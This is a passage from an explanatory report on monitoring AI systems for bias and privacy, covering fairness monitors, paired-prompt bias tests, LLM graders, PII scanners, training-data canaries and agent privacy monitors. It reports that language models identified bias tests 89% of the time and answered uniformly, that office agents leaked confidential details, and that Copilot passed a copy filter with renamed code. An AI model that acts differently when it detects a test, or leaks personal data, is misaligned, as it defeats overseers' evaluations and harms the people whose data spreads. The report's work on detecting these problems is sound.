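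In a test on a simulated bank with two lending policies, the monitor's ranges matched the true gap throughout. The policy that maximised only the bank's reward led to a smaller gap in credit scores over time than the policy that approved creditworthy people in both groups at equal rates.

The method wouldn't help the lender with its approval gap. Nobody can tell from a single decision how much a broken data feed or the closure of a large employer has changed group B's approval rate. The guarantee is also only pointwise, so it doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

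### When the monitor sees only part of the process

A watchdog outside the lender might see each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score or anything else that affects the outcome. Cano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and rarely switches between them. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But a monitor that can't detect which coin is in use will observe a long run of mostly heads or mostly tails and, if it treats the tosses as independent, will report with high confidence that the system is biased. A lender could cause the same problem by processing applications in large batches, with riskier applicants from group B in some batches than in others.

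To avoid this mistake, Henzinger and colleagues model the system as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. When some of the state is hidden, they must also assume that the process has settled into its long-run behaviour before monitoring starts and that it doesn't repeat in a fixed cycle. The monitor also needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the process takes to become independent of where it started. A higher limit makes the monitor report a wider range.

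Such a limit can be hard to find. For a simulated lender with 171 hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues could calculate only a very cautious one, about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps, the monitor's estimate of the gap had almost settled, but its range still ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible gap. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 for demographic parity would take about a trillion observations, or millions of years at 1,000 applications a week.

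In a much simpler example, the true mixing time was at most about 7 steps, but the general formula gave 205. Using 205 instead of 7 made the ranges about five times as wide. An outside watchdog would therefore gain far more from seeing the credit scores than from watching for longer.

### Writing the rule in FairMon

An operator still has to turn its chosen measure into software. In FairMon, the monitoring tool that Baumeister and colleagues released in September 2026, the lender's rule for demographic parity could be:

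```
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: groupB) - approved.prob(given: ¬groupB)) > 0.05
```

Each "prob" is an approval rate, ¬ means "not", and "abs" gives the size of the gap regardless of its direction. Red bars on FairMon's plots mark violations.

As written, this rule uses the lender's entire history, so after a fair year it would react very slowly to a change. Adding "over: 28d" inside each pair of brackets would limit it to the last four weeks. The operator can also keep the first few decisions from setting off an alarm by pulling each rate towards an expected value. FairMon's term for the strength of this pull is "confidence", which is unrelated to a confidence level. If a group has 8 approvals out of 20, an expected value of 0.6 with a strength of 20 would raise the measured 40% to 50%.

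Baumeister and colleagues give no guarantee about false alarms, and the rule above raises an alarm whenever the measured gap passes 0.05, even by chance. FairMon's language can carry a running value from one event to the next, so an operator could use it to track the sceptic's wealth and raise the alarm at a wealth of 40 instead of a gap of 0.05.

Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. For Google Play in December 2025, they calculated the daily share of decisions that were automated for each content language. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German it varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it came close to 100% at weekends.

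Baumeister and colleagues suggest that Google Play may have too few moderators fluent in some languages and may therefore rely too heavily on automation. The weekend pattern fits this explanation, since it would appear if German-speaking moderators worked mainly on weekdays. In that case, Italian speakers get less human review.

The data can't show whether this harms anyone, because the database doesn't record which decisions were wrong. Baumeister and colleagues also don't report how many German decisions there were each day, and if there were few, the daily share would vary widely by chance. To find out whether moderation treats one language worse, someone would have to check a sample of decisions in each language and compare the error rates.

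## Monitoring language models for bias

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot to its website, built on a supplier's language model, to answer people's questions before they apply. The detectors described so far need a stream of decisions and each person's group, and some also need a correct outcome. The chatbot produces text rather than decisions, few users state their group, and a question such as "Which loan would suit me?" may have no single right answer. The chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, so a difference between two replies may be due to chance.

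A lender can test a chatbot for bias by asking it the same question again while posing as a different person, which is harder to do with a loan officer.

### Sending paired prompts on a schedule

A paired-prompt test works like this:

1. Write a fixed set of realistic requests, such as "I earn $3,000 a month. Can I afford a $10,000 loan?"
2. Make copies that differ only in a group signal, usually a name. Use several names for each group, because any one name has associations of its own.
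3. Send each copy several times, in random order, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Turn each reply into a number, such as the loan amount it suggests, or 1 if it encourages the person to apply and 0 if it doesn't.
5. For each request, subtract group B's average from group A's, then average these differences.

Each round of the test produces one figure, which the lender can feed into a CUSUM. The test requires only calls to the model and some staff time, and it uses no personal data. But it covers only the requests someone thought to write, and it misses any bias triggered by how people write rather than by their names.

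The model may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When asked to rank four copies of one application under names associated with different races, the models tied them every time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and when asked the purpose of such requests, they described them as bias tests 89% of the time. A monitor built this way would report no gap even if the model treated real applicants unequally.

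Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by giving the names to applications of varying quality, rotating them so that each race had each quality level and list position equally often. Model outputs then identified it as a bias test without prompting only 2% of the time. The disguised test found no significant racial gap either, although in lending and triage it was too imprecise to rule out a small one. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic factor.

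They also found a false alarm in their own data. In a smaller trial with reworded instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to drop by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. But the two groups had been given different applications, and the drop almost vanished when the comparison used the same ones. A monitor can make the same mistake if it discards replies it can't read and those replies are more common for one group.

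A fixed set of requests also becomes dated. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026) proposes applying the same group-varied prompts to fresh news stories in each round. Fresh stories make the test more realistic, but a change in the result may then come from the news rather than the model. The lender could keep a fixed core of requests to detect change and add some new ones each quarter to look for biases the core misses.

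### Thirteen months of tests on five providers' models

The venture capital tests mentioned at the start used paired prompts. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, published in November 2026, Mika Facchini made 248,400 calls to models from five providers between September 2025 and October 2026. In each call, a model decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founders differed only in their names, the pronouns that matched those names, and their universities. A full test sent each of 216 profiles 25 times, or 5,400 calls.

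The models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 full tests that used the original pitch. University prestige isn't a protected attribute, and Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, but the preference was large enough to track over time. The models also favoured female founders in all 16 tests, usually by a smaller margin.

Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name. After a year, the extra amount it gave elite founders had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and its earlier preference for French names over White American ones seemed to have disappeared. The overall pattern across the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change was significant under the strictest test, which treats each name, not each call, as one observation. Five weeks later, the elite preference had hardly changed.

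The cause is unknown. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. But Facchini's 2025 records don't show which model version answered, so OpenAI could also have replaced the model without notice.

The replacements for the four original models all favoured elite founders too, but in different ways. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often than others but gave them only €9,000 more. A monitor that tracked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

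Whether a gap appears to grow or shrink can also depend on the unit of measurement. Between Mistral's two models, the elite gap fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, but it more than doubled in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's amounts varied much less. A monitor should therefore record the gap in its original units, along with the spread.

Facchini concludes that the bias persists across models, but that findings about any one model become outdated. The evidence for persistence comes from a single task. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), a study of the characters that models invent, found that several biases fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A new model could therefore be more or less biased than its predecessor.

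Providers' promises of notice before they retire a model range from none to six months:

| Provider | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Has not retired the model tested |
| Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirecting a name to another model | Listed only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
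| Google | None for stable versions | Gave 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 with a changelog entry dated the same day |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Providers can edit the documentation that states these notice periods at any time. None of the public contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period before a model changes, although large customers may negotiate better terms.

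### When to test again and what to record

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question in the field. Facchini recommends retesting whenever the provider announces a change or a version label changes. The lender should run the full test on the old and new models on the same day, while both are available. Three months is plenty of time for this, but three days is enough only if the test is ready to run.

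Unannounced changes require a routine test. If the lender tested once a year, a change at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average. With weekly tests, the average wait would be only half a week, but each test also has to be large enough to reveal the change. When half the calls come from each group, the standard error of the gap, measured in standard deviations, is about:

SE = 2 ÷ √(number of calls)

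A full test of 5,400 calls has a standard error of 0.03. A smaller weekly test that sends each of the 216 profiles three times, or 648 calls, has a standard error of 0.08. About eight weekly tests provide as much information as one full test. A large change would be visible in a single weekly test, and a CUSUM could add up the evidence for a small change over several weeks. A year of weekly tests would take about as many calls as six full tests.

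This formula accounts only for the randomness of individual replies. Results can also vary from run to run for reasons the customer can't see. The elite preference of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of a single test. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and Facchini couldn't tell whether the model had changed. The lender should repeat the test several times at the start and base its alarm level on the variation it finds.

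| When | What the lender runs |
|---|---|
| Every week | The 648-call test, with the result going into a CUSUM |
| Every three months | The full test, plus new and disguised requests |
| The provider announces a change, or a reply carries a new version label | The full test on the old and new models |
| The lender changes its own instructions or settings | The full test before and after the change |

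The lender should store each reply with the requested model name, the returned version label, the time, the settings, the exact instructions and the scoring rule. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the saved files from 2025 and 2026 were identical. The version label alone isn't enough, because Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while its label stayed the same.

### Grading replies to real requests

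A second method uses requests that people have really made, so it can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, developed a version of it at OpenAI:

1. Sample real conversations, remove personal details and keep only the first message, because later messages depend on the chatbot's replies.
2. Generate new replies to that message for users with names typical of each group.
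3. Show a second model, the grader, a pair of replies without saying which group received which. Ask whether giving one reply to one group and the other reply to the other group would reflect a harmful stereotype.
4. Ask again with the replies in the opposite order, and average the two ratings.
5. Subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

The subtraction removes differences due to chance. For example, one user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot chose between them at random regardless of the user's name, in a quarter of pairs the woman would get education projects and the man engineering projects, and in another quarter the reverse would happen, so the net rate would correctly be zero.

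Eloundou and colleagues applied this to six models, using 1.1 million ChatGPT prompts from late 2023 and early 2024. On random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate was highest for open-ended requests, such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race.

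Rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written. A monitor should therefore supply the name the same way the live system does.

The method requires many pairs when harm is rare. If the net rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the lender would need about 12,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Each pair takes two new replies and two ratings, so the test would take about 48,000 calls. The method misses bias that develops later in a conversation. It also requires access to users' messages, although the lender can use the private analysis methods described earlier so that staff don't have to read them.

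OpenAI has since replaced the models in the 2024 study, but it still uses a version of the test. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes over 600 prompts chosen because they produced high rates of bias in the older GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use. Using hard prompts makes the test much cheaper, but the right divisor could differ for a newer model, whose biases may appear in response to other requests. The undivided net rate on the hard prompts is a better input for a detector.

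Companies now use graders to measure other kinds of bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an effort to measure whether ChatGPT is politically objective. Anthropic has tested whether models treat opposing political requests even-handedly.

### How far to trust the grader

A grader can add biases of its own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the order of the replies can sway graders, and that graders tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Eloundou and colleagues initially told their grader which group had received which reply. The grader labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups from the grader reduced this error.

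How well graders agree with people depends heavily on the question. Eloundou and colleagues found that the correlation between the grader's ratings and average human ratings was 0.86 for gender stereotypes but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. Another grader they tried, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 0.69 for Hispanic users, so a lender may need different graders for different groups.

Agreement between graders and people varies just as much in later studies. In *AccessEval* (2025), which measures disability bias, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.86 depending on the grader. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports only 0.42 for the helpfulness of replies, although its human raters agreed with each other even less. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) found that a grader and a person gave the same label to 98.8% of 720 answers, but the task had only three possible labels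 and the person was one of the study's authors.

Even a very accurate grader can mislead when the problem is rare. If it catches a share r of the bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items violate policy, 90% of those are flagged, and 0.1% of the remaining items are flagged by mistake. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate, and about half of the flagged items are false positives.

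Grading errors that differ between groups can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the lender grades the replies its users received, and 2% of replies in each group discourage people from applying without good reason. The grader catches 90% of these in both groups. It also wrongly flags 1% of good replies to group A and 3% of good replies to group B, perhaps because more of group B's conversations are in a language it handles poorly. The measured rates are then 2.8% for group A and 4.7% for group B. Grading more conversations would only make the lender more confident in this false gap of about two percentage points.

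To correct this, people have to label a random sample from each group. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = grader's rate − average of (grader's label − human label)

Both labels are 1 for a bad reply and 0 for a good one. The grader's rate comes from the large set, and the average comes from the sample that people also labelled.

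The correction removes the grader's bias but adds uncertainty. If the grader labels 10,000 group B conversations and people check another 500, the corrected rate has a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. Using the 500 human labels alone would give an error of 0.6 points, so this grader makes the estimate worse. If the grader wrongly flagged only 0.2% of good replies, the error would fall to 0.3 points and the grader would be worth using. The lender should make this comparison before it relies on a grader, and its detector should use the corrected rates with their full margins of error.

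Human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry over into the correction. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), people agreed only moderately about which replies were socially biased. Several people, including members of the groups concerned, should therefore label each reply. The sample must also include every group the lender monitors. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method of calibrating a grader may not protect groups missing from the sample.

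A change of grader can look like a change in the chatbot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares graders based on Claude and GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. The same grader can also label the same reply differently from one run to the next. When *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran a grader twice on 200 replies, the stereotype labels matched 94% of the time. To detect changes in the grader, the lender can regrade the same few hundred old replies in every round. Because those replies never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader.

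### Following what happens to people

The third method ignores the text and measures what happens afterwards:

1. Choose a result that matters to people, such as who is shortlisted for a job or who applies for a loan.
2. Record that result, the model version and each person's group, or an estimate of it.
3. Calculate the gap between groups in each window and feed it into a detector.

If an employer uses a language model to shortlist candidates, monitoring who is shortlisted gives the earlier detectors the yes-or-no decisions they need. It also captures bias from any source, including how candidates write and how recruiters respond to the model's advice. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that organisations deploying a model are well placed to do this kind of evaluation because they are closer to the model's users than the provider is.

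The main drawbacks are having to collect group data and wait for results. The method can also miss people who drop out before measurement starts. Suppose the lender's chatbot begins to discourage people in group B from applying, and their applications fall from 200 a week to 180. The lender still approves 60% of them, so the approval gap stays at zero.

The lender may know nothing about the people who left, but it can track group B's share of all applications, which would fall from 20% to 18.4%. Chance moves that share by about 1.3 percentage points from week to week, so a CUSUM would probably need a month or two to detect the fall.

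The fall could also have another cause, such as a rival lender's advertising. To find out, the lender could hide the chatbot from a random half of its visitors for a few months. If group B's share of applications was lower among visitors who saw the chatbot, by more than chance would explain, the chatbot would be the likely cause. The lender could then use paired prompts to find out which replies were discouraging people from applying.

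## Detecting personal data in outputs and data flows

A chatbot that treats every group equally can still reveal one customer's personal data to another. Because a single reply can leak such data, a privacy monitor has to check every reply, preferably before the user sees it. The usual tool is an output scanner, which searches text for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and account numbers.

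### How an output scanner works

Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, is a well-documented example. Suppose the lender's chatbot is about to send "Maria Keller of 14 Mill Lane paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111." A scanner of this kind would process the reply in four steps:

1. Rules search for text with a fixed form, such as 16 digits in groups of four. A checksum, an arithmetic test that many official numbers are designed to pass, then removes accidental matches. For card numbers, the test doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the resulting digits and requires a total divisible by 10. Here the total is 30, so the number passes.
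2. A recogniser, a small model trained on labelled text, looks for names and addresses, which have no fixed form. It marks "Maria Keller" as a person and "14 Mill Lane" as an address.
3. Context rules adjust the confidence score of each match. The word "card" just before the number raises its score. The scanner then drops any match below a minimum score that the operator chooses.
4. The surrounding software blocks the reply, masks the personal data, or sends the reply unchanged and logs the event.

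The minimum score strongly affects what Presidio reports. In Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer*, a simple rule for numbers gives the "510" in "I live in 510 Broad st." a score of 0.5. The default minimum is 0, according to Microsoft's reference pages, so Presidio reports even weak matches until the operator raises it.

The right action depends on the type of data. A company might block outputs that contain tax numbers but only log that a phone number appeared, so a detector that confuses the two can trigger the wrong response. The log should record what type of data appeared and where, but not the data itself, or it will become a second copy of the leaked data. If investigators may need the original text, *Presidio Anonymizer*, the companion masking tool, can encrypt it so that only someone with the key can read it.

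Rules alone produce many false matches. Microsoft warns that any nine-digit number could be a driver's licence number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports about 1.28 million apparent phone numbers in the Pile, a large collection of training text, but a manual check of a sample suggested that only about 0.28 million were real. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only a quarter of Presidio's detections were correct, because it flagged mathematical notation as identifiers.

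### What recent detectors catch and miss

A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of the personal data present that it finds.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough to run on a laptop. It covers eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. OpenAI (2026) reports 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall on a large synthetic benchmark. In simpler tests that varied only the surrounding words, the filter found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, 57% when the phrase came after it, and 32% when the number stood alone. It found 67% of personal data when the digits were written as words.

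Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same model on 32 benchmarks. On most of the personal-data benchmarks, recall was between 70% and 85%, but precision was only 31% to 54%. Precision was lowest on medical and legal questions, where only the writer's own details are labeled as personal data, so correctly marking a doctor's name is scored as an error. Privacy Filter still did better than Presidio on every personal-data benchmark where Uppala compared them. It was best at detecting email addresses and worst at detecting people's names, which vary more between cultures.

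*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) presents a newer detector from Cisco that covers 12 types of structured identifier, such as card and passport numbers, but not names or street addresses. Hsu and Berlin adjusted it on 100,000 real chatbot conversations so that each type caused a false alarm in at most 0.1% of them. At that setting, it found 97.6% of card numbers in a multilingual benchmark, while detectors from NVIDIA and Fastino found 68.5% and 56.8%.

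These scores depend heavily on who labelled the benchmark. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the benchmark text using their written definitions. Their detector's recall for US social security numbers was 92% against the new labels but 24% against the original ones, with identical output. The original labels count the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, for example, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Operators should therefore test any detector on their own outputs, with labels that follow their own policy.

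A privacy monitor can also protect some groups less than others. Counting only cases where both sets of labels agreed, Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% of three types of identifier in each of six European languages, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. A lender with many Hindi-speaking customers should measure recall separately for each language.

Much sensitive information has no standard format. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, while two large language models found 74% and 77%. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as the last digits of a number. *CAMP* (2026) points out that Presidio also checks each message separately. If a chatbot mentions a customer's employer in one reply, her job title in the next and her debts in a third, every reply could pass even though together they identify her.

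### Why most alarms are false

When leaks are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day, 100 of which leak personal data, and a detector finds 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. It would catch 90 leaks but also flag 9,999 harmless replies, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real. Reviewing every alarm for one minute would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts each day.

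Harmless items are so numerous that even a detector with a small error rate produces many false alarms, as in the earlier example of rare policy violations.

A second, more careful check of the flagged replies changes the result. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real leaks and only 2% of the false alarms:

| Method | Leaks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
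| Detector that wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The same detector plus a second check | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Detector that wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The stricter detector plus a second check | 81 | 20 | 80% |

The second check wrongly dismisses nine of the 90 leaks the detector finds. The company can avoid much of the harm from these mistakes by masking everything the detector flags and using the second check only to decide what people review. All 90 leaks would then be masked, though about 1% of harmless replies would lose a number or a name. Reviewers could also reach the real cases sooner, which matters if the law sets a deadline for reporting them.

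A large language model can do the second check because it reads only 10,000 replies instead of a million. Hsu and Berlin designed their small detector as a first stage that takes little compute for this kind of system. They also recommend applying checksums at a later stage, because a checksum would reject a partly masked card number that the operator might still want to see. The card checksum removes nine in ten false matches on random 16-digit numbers.

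The table assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. If both mistake the same type of order number for an account number, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms. The stricter detector is also harder to build than it looks, because Hsu and Berlin's limit of 0.1% applies to each type of identifier. A scanner that looks for all 12 types could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

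Correctly detected personal data may not be a leak. A chatbot that confirms appointments will include names and phone numbers in many of its replies, and nearly all of them will go to the right person. Comparing each detected value with the current user's input and account records would show that most of these replies are not leaks.

### Matching outputs against training data

An output scanner can find a phone number but can't show where the model got it. An operator who suspects that the model memorised the number can search the training data for it.

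To detect longer passages copied from the training text, software can divide that text into overlapping runs of, say, 20 words and store a short fingerprint of each. It then fingerprints every output the same way and looks for matches. Shorter runs would match common phrases and standard legal wording, while longer ones would miss brief disclosures. A phone number is shorter than any sensible run, so the operator needs a separate index of fingerprints for the identifiers in the training data. That index needs protection because someone who stole it could recover the phone numbers by computing the fingerprint of every possible number.

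Exact matching fails when the model changes the wording. Suppose the training data contains "Maria Keller, 41, was treated for hepatitis in May" and the model writes "In May, 41-year-old Maria Keller received treatment for hepatitis." The second sentence discloses everything in the first, but the two never share more than two consecutive words.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that a filter meant to stop GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, from reproducing training code could miss altered copies. When the researchers asked for a different naming style, Copilot produced memorised code with renamed variables, and the filter let it through. Even without such a request, Copilot sometimes altered heavily duplicated text enough to pass the filter.

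Approximate matching allows for small changes, for example by counting how many words differ between two passages. Google measured both exact and approximate copying in its evaluations of Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2. Catching complete rewording requires comparing meanings, which takes more computation and introduces the grading errors described earlier. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for the memory of AI agents, looks for exact matches first and uses a language model to check for paraphrases only when there are none. An operator could do the same with outputs that name a person.

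### Planting test strings before retraining

Matching can find a leak only after the model has produced the text, but operators can test for memorisation in advance by planting canaries, which are invented secrets, in the training data. Because the secrets are invented, nobody is harmed if the model reveals one.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. In one experiment, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Given the opening words and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number correctly.

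A model can partly memorise a secret without ever producing it in a test, so Carlini and colleagues also measured how highly the model ranks the secret among all possible alternatives:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

Suppose the lender retrains its chatbot every three months on old conversations and adds the invented sentence "Jonas Reed's security code is 4821." After training, it uses the model to calculate the probability of the same sentence with each of the 10,000 possible codes, then ranks the codes from most to least likely.

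| Rank of 4821 | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker would need. If the model has learned nothing about the code, its rank is random, and the chance of an exposure of at least x is about 1 in 2ˣ. A single canary would therefore reach an exposure of 10 by chance about one time in a thousand. With 64 canaries, at least one would reach 10 by chance in about 6% of retrainings, so the lender should account for the number of canaries when it sets its alarm level.

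An attacker can't always extract a secret that has high exposure. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, with canaries (planted phrases) that appeared up to 10,000 times in the training data. Exposure reached only 10, and their extraction method could not recover the canaries. Canaries that appeared very rarely left no measurable trace.

How the operator plants the canaries can change the result more than the operator might expect. At OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, varied several features of the test:

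| What changed | Model | Median exposure before | Median exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight appearances moved from the first fifth of training to the last | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Other canaries, some repeated more often, joined those that appeared four times | GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.3 |

Whether the code appeared in the model's input during training had the largest effect on exposure. When a customer's message contained the code and the reply repeated it, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model learned to copy the code instead of memorizing it. When only the reply contained the code, exposure reached the maximum within 16 appearances.

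A lender that wants to compare one retraining with the next should therefore keep the number, wording and timing of its canaries the same. It should also plant them in the form that real secrets take in its data. If agents' replies in the old conversations often contain account details that the customer never typed, canaries that appear in both the customer's message and the agent's reply would make the model look much safer than it is. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with it replaced by another value.

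A customer can't plant canaries in the training data of a model that its supplier has already trained, but it can plant them in its own data if it trains the model further. Calculating exposure also requires access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, the customer can only prompt the model for the secret and check whether the output contains it, which misses partial memorisation.

### When identifying data is not a leak

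Scanners and canaries can show that personal data appeared in an output or that a model memorised it, but not whether the recipient was entitled to it. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five features that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is shared). A flow violates privacy if any of these features breaks the norms of the setting.

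*Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient would expect a doctor to see but not a bank's loan officer. The clinic assistant described at the start of this account can be judged in the same way. In each row below, the clinic is the sender and a patient is the subject:

| Recipient | Type of information | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Diagnosis | The patient has claimed for the treatment | Yes |
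| Employer | Diagnosis | The patient has not agreed | No |
| Employer | Dates of absence | The patient asked for a sick note | Yes |

A scanner that monitors a clinic's messages needs to check who will receive each message as well as whether it names a patient. The clinic has to send messages naming patients to do its work, but a patient's diagnosis should not reach their employer.

The hard part is deciding what the norms are. Privacy laws settle some cases, and surveys can show what people consider appropriate in others. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of AI agents and checked each forbidden disclosure against the text of a law or policy. They also had a language model judge each one from three points of view, ranging from strict to relaxed about privacy, and kept only those it judged inappropriate from all three. This makes the test fairer but excludes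 disputed cases, which a monitor in a real office would also have to decide.

### Monitoring agents' emails, tool calls and memory

An AI agent does tasks by making tool calls, each of which uses a program, for example to read a calendar or send an email. Agents can see far more personal data than a task requires, and they choose what to pass on.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes details from a confidential background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. All 12 combinations completed at least 93% of the tasks, so even agents that did the work well often leaked information.

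These rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked and worded the requests to encourage oversharing. The comparisons are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, a different agent program, so an operator needs to test the whole system and not just the model. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

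The agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. Pattern-based scanners are therefore strongest on the data that agents leak least. They are unlikely to flag a colleague's travel plans or food preferences that should have been left out of a message.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, built a monitor that uses contextual integrity instead. It works alongside the agent:

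1. After the agent reads emails, documents or messages, a second model lists the personal facts in them, with the five features of each possible flow.
2. Before the agent sends anything, the second model compares the draft with this list and decides whether each fact is appropriate for that recipient and purpose.
3. The monitor lets the fact through, replaces it with something more general, or blocks it. For example, "is having chemotherapy" might become "is on leave".

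The test used 389 tasks and five agents, and three language models judged whether each final message leaked protected information. The table gives averages across the agents, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 3.

| Protection | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| A general instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Monitor that looks for other people's PII | 26.5% | 2.55 |
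| Monitor that allows only what the task needs | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Monitor that applies contextual integrity | 17.8% | 2.59 |

Telling the agent to be careful did little to reduce leaks, but checking its messages cut them by 43% to 62%, depending on the monitor's rule, and barely reduced its usefulness on average. The simple rule of sharing only what the task needs did almost as well as the full theory, so an operator that hasn't worked out its norms in detail could reasonably start with that rule.

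Some cases were worse than the average suggests. In one task, the monitor replaced so many details with generalities that the message no longer answered the question. Language models judged both leaks and helpfulness, and Wang and Zhang had not yet checked those judgements against people's. Every task came from a collection of privacy scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how often the monitor would interfere with routine messages that pose no risk.

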